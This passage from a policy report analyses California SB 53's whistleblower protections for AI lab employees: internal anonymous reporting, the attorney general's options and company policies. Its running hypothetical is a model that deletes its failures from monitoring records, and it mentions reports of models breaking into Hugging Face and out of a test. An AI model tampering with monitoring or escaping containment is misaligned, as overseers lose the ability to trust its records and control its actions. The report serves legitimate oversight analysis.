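| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | No | Injunction, attorney's fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty up to $10,000, punitive damages for willful violations |
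| Federal bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific and the company fails to respond appropriately | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

If the researcher and the engineer worked in New York, their positions would be almost the same. Both could report a substantial and specific danger, and the Institute notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. Unlike California's law, Section 740 usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger. This could prevent an employee from warning the state quietly. Even with this requirement, the engineer would be much better off in New York than in California.

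The federal bill would also help the engineer, wherever the job was. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Because this wording concerns the company's response and not the danger alone, an employee who warns the government before the company has had time to respond might not qualify. The bill also covers security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology.

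The bill's remedies are stronger than SB 53's. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they could not sign these rights away in an employment contract or arbitration clause. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports the bill but wants it to protect people besides employees and contractors.

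The Senate referred the bill to committee in 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment adds coverage for contractors, although Luskin and AIWI read the original bill as already covering them. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. As of late August 2026, all of these were still proposals.

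Congress could also weaken California's protections. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend such laws for three years. If a preemption law displaced section 1107.1 without replacing it, the researcher would have the same protection as the engineer has now, which covers only reporting a violation. If it also displaced the Transparency Act, most of what either of them could report would no longer be a violation.

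## The anonymous internal reporting process

The protections against retaliation matter only when an employer knows, or thinks it knows, who made a report. Section 1107.1(e) of SB 53 also requires every large frontier developer to run a process through which covered employees can report anonymously inside the company (the internal process). Smaller frontier developers don't have to offer one.

Most people with a concern about their employer seem to raise it inside the company first. AIWI's 2025 *Call on AI Companies* cites US Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to fix the problem internally. The researcher who found the model deleting its failures may well do the same. An internal report doesn't reach the state or the public, but it can change what the company has to disclose to them.

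### From the report to the board

Suppose the researcher files an anonymous report on January 5. The grounds are the same as for a protected disclosure (a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Transparency Act), but the researcher only has to believe in good faith that the information indicates one of them.

The company must then send the researcher a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and no minimum content for an update, so a company could arguably comply by writing "still under review" every month. The Institute for Law & AI still counts the updates as an advantage, because an employee who finds the response inadequate can take the matter outside the company. The updates may also provide evidence for an outside report. If the April update describes the deletions as a minor bug and the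 case as closed, the researcher has good reason to think the company never filed an incident report, which is hard to find out any other way.

The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The board might therefore first hear about the deletions at the end of March, twelve weeks after the report. But the company has only 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and that period could start well before the board meets. Once someone responsible for such risks has described the deletions to the company in writing, the company can hardly claim that it hasn't discovered them, although it can still dispute that they meet the definition of an incident.

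The quarterly sharing has a similar effect on the ban on false statements. An executive who has received a report that the model evaded its monitoring, and then assures customers that it never has, will struggle to show good faith. The sharing leaves a dated record of what the company's leaders knew, which may be the most useful thing about the process when evidence appears after a release.

The company's duty to share a report with its officers and directors doesn't extend to any of them accused of wrongdoing in it. Read literally, this exception still allows the company to show the report to the accused person. If the researcher describes what the model does without accusing anyone, the exception doesn't apply, and the report goes to every officer, including the one who approved the release.

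### Who can use it, and how they find out

The company has to open the process only to covered employees. The engineer on the product team probably isn't one and might have no access, and contractors might not either. A company may find it awkward to keep the engineer out, because checking that someone is a covered employee usually means asking them to log in to a process that is meant to be anonymous. The Institute argues that any employee who reports a violation of law through the process should have protection under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. The Institute leaves open whether companies will let all employees use the process.

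Every frontier developer, large or small, must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights and responsibilities under section 1107.1. The California Legislature offered two ways of doing this:

- display a notice in every workplace at all times, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and send one periodically to those who work remotely;
- send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year, and make sure that they receive and acknowledge it.

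If a company sends the yearly notice only to covered employees, it first has to decide who they are, and an employee who has signed for the notice then has good evidence of being covered. A company that wants to avoid making that decision can put up a poster instead.

### How a company can answer someone it can't identify

A company can send monthly updates to an unidentified employee through a two-way anonymous portal. The employee fills in a form on a website without giving a name or email address and receives a random code. The company posts its questions and updates in the portal, and the employee uses the code to read and answer them.

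AIWI runs a portal of this kind for Third Opinion, a service that puts insiders' questions to outside experts without revealing confidential information. *Launching Third Opinion*, the group's announcement of the service, explains that the portal uses GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and nonprofits also use. Users connect through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and all communication stays inside the portal. AIWI deletes a conversation's data after at most 21 days of inactivity. A developer would need to keep data longer, or it might delete an inactive case before the first monthly update was due.

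Such software hides who is connecting, but only if the employee is careful. A researcher who opens the portal on a work laptop may leave traces in the company's network logs. In AIWI's example for users, the worried employee uses a private computer. The contents of the report can also reveal who wrote it, which is harder to prevent.

### When only six people know

Suppose the company has 2,000 employees and only six have seen the logs in which the model deleted its failures. An anonymous report about the deletions effectively narrows the source to those six. Without further clues, each has about a 17 percent chance of being the source, compared with 0.05 percent if anyone in the company could have written the report.

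With only six candidates, weak clues are enough to make one person a strong suspect. Suppose a manager remembers the researcher arguing about the logs in a meeting, and thinks this makes the researcher five times as likely to have written the report as any of the other five. The manager's estimate of the chance that the researcher wrote it rises from 1 in 6 to 5 in 10, or half. If the report quotes a file that only two of the six ever opened, the manager can reach the same estimate for each of those two without remembering the meeting.

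Restricting the process to covered employees makes this worse. If sixty people know about the deletions but only six of them can use the portal, the report again points to one of six. The Institute warns of this problem and expects that companies will often be able to work out who reported. It adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar them from trying. Luskin criticizes the law for having no explicit confidentiality rule for employees' reports, although it requires anonymity in the internal process. A duty of confidentiality could stop a colleague who has guessed the employee's name from passing it on, which anonymity can't do.

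The researcher could make the report vaguer, but it would then be less likely to describe a *specific* danger and harder for the company to investigate. The company could help by opening the portal to all staff and circulating safety findings more widely. But companies may be becoming less open. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Koch said that AI companies had become a lot more secretive over the previous two or three years. The host, Nathan Labenz, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying that he often couldn't tell the person at the next desk what he was working on.

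### Good faith to report, reasonable cause to sue

If the company identifies the researcher, the lower standard of belief no longer helps, because protection from retaliation still requires reasonable cause. The Institute counts this mismatch among the law's limitations.

If the researcher has seen three deletions, can't reproduce them, and sincerely fears that the model is learning to escape oversight, the researcher believes this in good faith. But a court could still decide that three unexplained deletions aren't reasonable cause to believe in a danger of catastrophe. The researcher would then have no claim under section 1107.1(a).

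Having two standards has some merit. A low bar for internal reports brings in early, uncertain findings that a sensible company should want to hear about, and a higher bar for lawsuits discourages employees from filing a flimsy report to protect themselves from a bad performance review. But employees have to decide whether to report before they know what a judge would think of their evidence. It would have been safer to protect good-faith use of the internal process in its own right, since these reports stay inside the company and put few of its secrets at risk.

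The recipient may also be a problem, because section 1107.1(a) doesn't mention the internal process, and a company lawyer or outside firm that runs the portal might not be one of its permitted recipients. Courts have to construe SB 53 liberally, so they would probably not let employees lose protection for using a process the law requires. They will find it harder to treat "good faith" and "reasonable cause" as the same standard, because the Legislature used both phrases in the same section.

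Anonymity also complicates any later lawsuit. The researcher has to prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company can reply that it did not know who wrote the report.

### What if the process is poor, or doesn't exist?

SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't define the word. The Institute describes two arrangements that could deter people from reporting. In one, the channel is run by the company's in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, not the employee. In the other, an executive whom a report might accuse is in charge of it.

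The text implies that the process must at least let employees report anonymously and let the company send them updates. A form that requires a company login fails the first requirement, and a suggestion box fails the second. A court might also reasonably ask whether the investigators can understand a technical report and whether they have any independence from the team that built the model. A company that sends the researcher's report to the managers responsible for the model's release date has arguably not provided a reasonable process, even if its portal works well.

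A large developer that offers no internal reporting process would risk only a fine of up to $10,000, the amount the Institute cites for breaking California's whistleblower rules. The $1 million maximum doesn't apply because it covers only violations of the Transparency Act, while the Labor Code requires the internal process.

Employees may be able to enforce the duty themselves. Section 1107.1 lets a covered employee seek an injunction and provides for attorney's fees after a successful action for "a violation of this section," a phrase that isn't limited to retaliation. So the researcher could plausibly ask a court to order the company to set up an anonymous reporting process, but would normally have to sue by name.

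A company's frontier AI framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety procedures. If the company lists the anonymous process among them and then doesn't run it, it has violated its framework, and the attorney general can seek the larger penalty of up to $1 million. This creates a poor incentive, because a company can avoid the risk by leaving the process out of its framework.

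### What the companies have published

OpenAI was the first of the main developers to publish its whistleblowing policy. Its Raising Concerns Policy dates from October 2024, a few months after the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found the policy rather general, with little detail on specific protections. It also objected that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would have to respond on the company's behalf. OpenAI updated the policy after that criticism, in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic.

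In November 2025, Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic's website named three channels through which employees could raise AI safety concerns, and the company planned to publish more soon. In the company survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI reported having a policy that it kept private. A table in AIWI's *AI Companies* lists OpenAI as the only developer with a public policy. It lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having disclosed only that a policy exists, though its entry for Anthropic may be out of date.

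The most detailed scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025). The table below compares them with the scores in the July 2025 edition. All scores are out of 10, and the last three columns show November scores on individual criteria.

| Company | Overall, July | Overall, November | Range of people protected | Ease of finding the policy | Information on outside reporting |
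| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For comparison, the institute gave ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, 8.35 in July. None of the companies came close.

The large gains by Google and Anthropic between July and November probably overstate how much their policies improved. By November, Anthropic had told the institute more about whom its policy protects and how it guards confidentiality, so some of the gain presumably reflects better information. This also explains how a company could score 10 for the range of people its policy protects and 0 for making the policy accessible to them. Such a policy does little for former employees or suppliers, because they can't read it.

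The scores predate SB 53 taking effect, and they grade companies' policies rather than how companies treat the people who use them. An older evaluation cited by AIWI, covering more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, put Google among the bottom three. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports newer overall grades from the institute, with a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but those grades cover safety practices in general rather than whistleblowing specifically.

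There are no public figures on how often employees use these channels. AIWI found that none of the developers it tracks publishes outcomes, such as the number of reports, how many the company resolved, or what share of the people who reported later left. Companies can disclose such figures, and 54 percent of those in a 2024 Dutch study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Koch said in the podcast interview that he knew of no frontier company that shared its figures even with its own staff.

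SB 53 only partly changes this. Directors of large developers should now see every report made through the process, so a company could publish a yearly count with little extra work. But it has no duty to do so, and the attorney general's yearly statistics will cover only reports that the office has reviewed, so a board could receive many reports about a released model without anyone outside the company knowing.

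AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their policies and results. One company, which The Information did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

### What lab employees told AIWI

AIWI has also surveyed the people these channels are for. Koch discussed early results with The Cognitive Revolution soon after the campaign began, while the first survey was still open. AIWI had sent separate links for each company through its network and directly to employees, then added a public call for responses. It collected no names or contact details.

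Koch reported these results:

- About half of respondents had low confidence in their own ability to assess risks.
- 55 percent worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but didn't know that it existed or where to find it.
- The vast majority had received no training on it.
- More than 90 percent couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers.
- All of them supported publishing the policies.

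According to Ganz and Koch, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Their answers predate SB 53's first year in force, so they can't show what employees think of the attorney general's office now that it has begun to recruit AI expertise. The question also combines understanding with action, so someone who trusts officials to understand a report about a deceptive model but expects them to do nothing would give the same answer as someone who thinks they wouldn't understand it.

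Neither account gives the number of respondents, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Six out of eleven is 55 percent and ten out of eleven is 91 percent, so the published figures would fit a sample of eleven as well as one of several hundred. Even a unanimous answer from a small sample leaves some uncertainty. If AIWI had picked 20 employees at random and all 20 had lacked confidence in the government, as many as 14 percent of all employees could still have been confident, at the usual 95 percent level of certainty.

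AIWI didn't pick the survey's respondents at random, either. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues and more distrustful of official channels, so the unanimous result most likely exaggerates the distrust. But the survey may understate how many employees are unaware of their company's whistleblowing policy. Respondents probably know more about the policy than their average colleague, and most of them still didn't know it existed or couldn't find it. That makes the 55 percent more credible as a sign of a real problem, though not as an estimate of its size.

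A self-selected sample can reliably show only that certain experiences exist. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than being fired. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is accurate, the company was undermining anonymity before anyone had reported anything. SB 53's notice requirement should help employees who don't know the policy, since a poster on the wall reaches people who would never ask about it. It does much less to address the fear of subtle consequences, which are also the hardest kind of retaliation to prove.

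The two standards of belief are more of a problem because the respondents doubted their own judgment. Koch recalled that a senior member of one company's safety staff considered the difficulty of assessing risks an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior employees often rated it lower, though he cautioned that the sample was small. Someone with such doubts could easily report in good faith but might hesitate to claim reasonable cause.

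Trust may have fallen further since the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The researchers dispute this. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that one of them, Jasmine Wang, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported the mistake within minutes. The dispute is mainly about contact with outside safety organizations, so it isn't a test of the anonymous process, but it could make colleagues more reluctant to put a concern in writing.

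A newer survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University may give a better picture. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. To screen out impostors without asking for names, AIWI uses controlled entry links, checks for contradictory answers, and includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. In June 2026 AIWI was still collecting responses and planned to publish a report.

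## What the attorney general can do with a report

If the April update calls the deletions a minor bug and closes the case on the researcher's internal report, the researcher can take the finding to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office's options then depend mainly on whether the researcher reports a violation of the Transparency Act or a danger that involves no legal violation.

### Calling the hotline

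SB 53 lets covered employees use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. California Labor Code section 1102.7 requires the attorney general to run the hotline for people who know of possible violations of state or federal law, or of a company's fiduciary duties to its shareholders, investors or employees.

A notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations lists the attorney general's whistleblower hotline as 1-800-952-5225. The California Department of Justice's *General Contact Form* (2023) gives the same number for the Public Inquiry Unit, which takes questions and complaints from the general public. So the first person to hear about a model that tampers with its monitoring records may well know nothing about AI. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier suggested a designated state hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, so that officials would handle sensitive disclosures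 securely, but the Legislature relied on the existing line.

The attorney general must refer each call to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation." A report that a developer broke the Transparency Act should stay in the office, because only the attorney general can sue over it. The appropriate authority is less clear when the reported danger breaks no law. The hotline's statute mentions only violations, and SB 53 opened the line to reports of danger without naming an authority to handle them. The Institute for Law & AI says that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. If the researcher can show that an electric utility relies on the model, the state's utility regulator would be a sensible choice. Otherwise, there may be no authority to refer the call to.

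The researcher's call can't by itself start the limitations period for the state to sue the company. The attorney general's office has no duty to tell the researcher what it does with the report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative warns that insiders left "up in the air" may go public instead, and points to the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, which generally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

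### Who else may see the report

The hotline statute requires confidentiality during the initial review, so the Institute slightly overstates the problem when it says that reports to state agencies have no confidentiality requirement. But the statute doesn't define when that review ends, and it covers only information that comes in through the hotline, so it may not protect a researcher who emails a state lawyer directly.

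Covered employees' reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. The attorney general's office can therefore refuse if a journalist or the company asks for the researcher's report. The exemption doesn't stop officials from sharing the report on their own initiative. SB 53 expressly allows the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

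Before sending a report to another agency, the attorney general must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the employee's identity, although the attorney general's annual report must protect employee confidentiality. A careful official would remove the researcher's name, but that does little to hide who the researcher is when only six people have seen the logs. California's public-records exemption also doesn't cover a copy held by a federal agency.

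Other states can also seek information directly from the company. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes an August 2026 subpoena in which Alabama asks OpenAI to name everyone who raised a safety concern. The subpoena grew out of a letter in which 15 state attorneys general also asked OpenAI not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. California's confidentiality rules don't cover a company's own records, so an employee who complained to a manager by name is more exposed to a demand like Alabama's than one who only called the hotline.

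### Violations

A case about a violation is fairly straightforward if the researcher has the right documents. For example, an email might show that the company concluded in January that the deletions were a critical safety incident, and the April update might show that it never filed a report.

The attorney general could then sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Multiple violations could increase the total, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If the model deleted failures at 40 customers and the company reported none of it, a court might count one unreported incident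 or 40, for a maximum penalty of $1 million or $40 million.

Only the attorney general can seek this penalty. The researcher can't enforce the Transparency Act if the office declines to, and SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of the money.

The penalty also applies only to large frontier developers. The Transparency Act imposes duties on smaller frontier developers too, but sets no penalty for neglecting them. Their employees are protected for reporting violations that the state can't punish under that act. The attorney general might be able to sue instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and allows injunctions and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which supports using the Unfair Competition Law this way, but the approach is untested for SB 53 violations.

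### Lawful dangers

If the researcher has good evidence of a danger but none of a violation, the Institute concludes that the attorney general has "no clear mandate to intervene." The Transparency Act doesn't authorize the office to make a company withdraw a model, add a safeguard or run another test, even after a violation, since the act's only remedy is money.

The office can still pass the warning to someone with more power, or ask the company about it. The most useful thing it can do is probably to look for a violation in the same facts. A memo explaining a danger will often include when managers learned of the deletions, what the framework required them to do next, and what executives told customers afterwards. The researcher may not know that any of this shows a violation, but a state lawyer might. So it makes sense for a report of danger to include dates and the titles of relevant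 documents, even if the researcher isn't accusing the company of anything.

The attorney general also has powers that don't come from SB 53, and Bonta used one in 2026. He opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though the Office of Emergency Services considered the episode below the threshold for an incident report. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that his office had subpoenaed OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader probe of cybersecurity risks from the company's models.

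An investigative subpoena compels a company to produce information before anyone has filed a lawsuit. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments issue these subpoenas for matters within their jurisdiction. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, Bonta was watching whether AI companies comply with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Bonta said in a statement quoted in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that developers' responsibility to prevent cyberattacks applies during testing and "once models are placed into service."

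This power would fit well with a whistleblower's report. The researcher may be afraid to hand over logs that contain trade secrets, but can tell investigators which logs exist and which weeks to ask for. The office still needs a law that the company may have broken. If the company sold the model to customers by promising reliable monitoring, consumer protection law could plausibly apply. If it promised nothing and nobody has lost anything, it is hard to see which law would apply. The Institute is therefore right about the Transparency Act, but the attorney general can do somewhat more than that act alone allows.

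The attorney general's position is stronger still with OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which Attorney General Rob Bonta accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in this agreement and a parallel one with Delaware. The group thinks the most important is a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. If an employee reported that directors had kept a dangerous model on sale to protect revenue, Bonta might have grounds to act under the agreement even if the decision broke no statute. Other developers' employees can't rely on the agreement, and breaching it isn't in itself a violation of SB 53. An OpenAI employee would still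 have to meet SB 53's danger test to be protected.

### Why two agencies hold the evidence

Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the attorney general would have enforced the law and received companies' incident reports. The office could also have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis that month. By September, lawmakers had moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. They had also removed the attorney general's rulemaking power, a change the California Assembly committee listed among those made to address opposition. The Department of Technology now recommends updates to the definitions, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

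As a result, neither agency automatically receives all the information. To find out whether the company reported the deletions, the attorney general's staff have to ask the Office of Emergency Services, which may share incident reports with other state agencies but doesn't have to. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are harder to get. SB 53 doesn't list them among the documents that the agencies may pass on, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A state lawyer investigating a false summary could make a good case for seeing it, or could demand the company's own copy.

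Sending incidents to an emergency agency makes some sense, because it can prepare for a danger without first deciding whether anyone broke the law. But the Institute says the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and on a literal reading SB 53 doesn't protect a covered employee who reports a lawful danger there. The law does protect such a report to the attorney general, who has clear powers mainly over violations. The Institute recommends that the two offices work closely together.

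### The public record of 2026

As of early December 2026, there are no publicly known reports by covered employees to the attorney general under SB 53, retaliation lawsuits under section 1107.1, or civil penalties under the Transparency Act. Outsiders have alleged violations, including in a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. The Hugging Face investigation didn't depend on a whistleblower. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and disclosed the break-in itself, and that OpenAI acknowledged its models' role days later.

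More is on record about how the agencies prepared. Today's General Counsel's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted in January that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) hadn't released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime. The portal Cal OES described has since opened for incidents and companies' internal-use summaries. The agency has also gained at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues while at Oxford.

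Bonta's office has also been building its expertise in AI. In a February interview with Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its knowledge through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program." The Legislature was then considering a bill to require such a program. The examples in the interview were mostly consumer harms, such as chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people. In January the office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images generated by its chatbot, Grok. Bonta told Reuters that a company that stops the conduct doesn't get "a pass on what you did," which matters for a developer that quietly fixes a model after an employee complains.

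By September, the office's attention had shifted toward the risks that SB 53 covers. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the attorney general calling scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office." The employees in AIWI's survey doubted that the office's staff could assess a technical report about a deceptive model, and none of this evidence shows whether they were right.

The lack of any known report is weak evidence that nobody made one. The employee has good reason to stay quiet, the office must keep hotline calls confidential at first, and a company that learns of a complaint is unlikely to announce it. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that the attorney general would receive no reports in 2026, and a 90 percent chance that any reports would stay secret all year. Hearing nothing would then raise the probability that there were none to only about 53 percent. The absence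 of retaliation lawsuits is somewhat more informative because court filings are usually public, but a private settlement or arbitration could still hide a dispute.

### The first annual report

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, beginning January 1, 2027. These reports may provide better evidence. They must combine and anonymize the disclosures, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security, or that other laws forbid the office to disclose.

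With only a few companies and probably few disclosures, the attorney general may not be able to publish much without identifying someone. If the office reviewed three disclosures in 2026, it could safely give that number, and it might be able to add that two concerned violations and one a danger. But if it wrote that the danger came from a model that deletes failures from its monitoring records, the researcher's managers would recognize their company at once and would have six suspects. Statistical agencies often withhold counts below about ten for this reason, and the attorney general may never have that many disclosures.

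The total will also be incomplete. It covers disclosures the attorney general has reviewed, so a hotline call the office refers elsewhere may not count. It won't include disclosures made only to a manager or a federal authority. The product engineer's report of a violation probably won't count either, because the engineer isn't a covered employee.

Even a count without details would be useful. A count of zero would expose no one, and would show legislators that the office had reviewed no disclosures from covered employees in the law's first year. Legislators could also compare the count with the Office of Emergency Services' yearly report on incidents. If several employees had complained about unreported incidents and companies had reported none, legislators would have reason to ask questions, even without names.

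### Could the researcher go to Europe?

The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the European Union's AI Act, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches anonymously and use a secure inbox to answer follow-up questions.

The EU's AI Office has some advantages over California's attorney general in handling a finding about a released model. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing that risk while the models are in use, so ignoring the deletions could break European law even if it breaks no law in California. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever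 is higher.

Because the researcher works in California, they would have to rely mostly on anonymity when reporting to the AI Office. The office isn't on section 1107.1's list of permitted recipients, and section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations of American law. The federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not foreign ones. A colleague employed in Dublin could rely on European whistleblower protections, which have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

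### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

The protections in SB 53 could also disappear before a court interprets them. Bonta opposed a proposed 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which failed in July 2025, according to the California Department of Justice. The Federal Communications Commission then asked whether it could override such laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Department of Justice, 2025) records that Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected that December. President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws in court can't cancel SB 53 by itself, and the law was still in force in November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published their report on carrying it out. The threat would become serious if Congress passed a law like the three-year suspension in the House draft.

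Even a law that nullified all of SB 53 would probably leave the hotline, section 1102.5 and the attorney general's subpoena power in place, because they apply to every industry.

The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of SB 53's incident reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law, so its employees could still report the failure to the attorney general. But the federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send incident reports to California, so the state could depend more on insiders to learn about incidents.

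Even without new legislation, SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. If the researcher found the deletions in a version of the model supplied to the Defense Department, and the contract forbade disclosure to state officials, the company could argue that the law doesn't protect a report to Bonta's office. The researcher might then have to take the warning to a federal authority, possibly the same department that bought the model.

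## What developers' own reports have left out

The researcher can tell the attorney general something new only if the company hasn't already published it. Developers publish a good deal about their models, and several times in 2026 outsiders could compare those reports with what became known later. A watchdog group found one gap by reading OpenAI's documents closely. An outside evaluator found another because Anthropic gave it access. That year, both companies also published damaging findings that no outsider had discovered.

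The reason a finding is missing affects what an employee can do about it. A safety report on the model that deletes its failures might omit the deletions because:

- nobody looked, so no one ever compared the monitoring records with what the model had done;
- someone found the deletions, but the company chose not to publish them;
- the company wrote about them and then redacted the passage;
- the company published them late or in softened form, perhaps six months afterwards as "gaps in logging."

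### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying risks. The company said it was "activating the associated safeguards."

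Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released such a model without them, which would violate SB 53 because the law binds a large developer to its own framework.

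OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

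Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know how autonomous the model was. It had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but it assumed that the model did, and it made no such assumption about autonomy. That difference is defensible if the proxy results were clear, and the people who ran the tests would know whether they were.

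Officials have not announced an outcome in the case. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning the same safeguards, this time for large-scale use of models inside the company.

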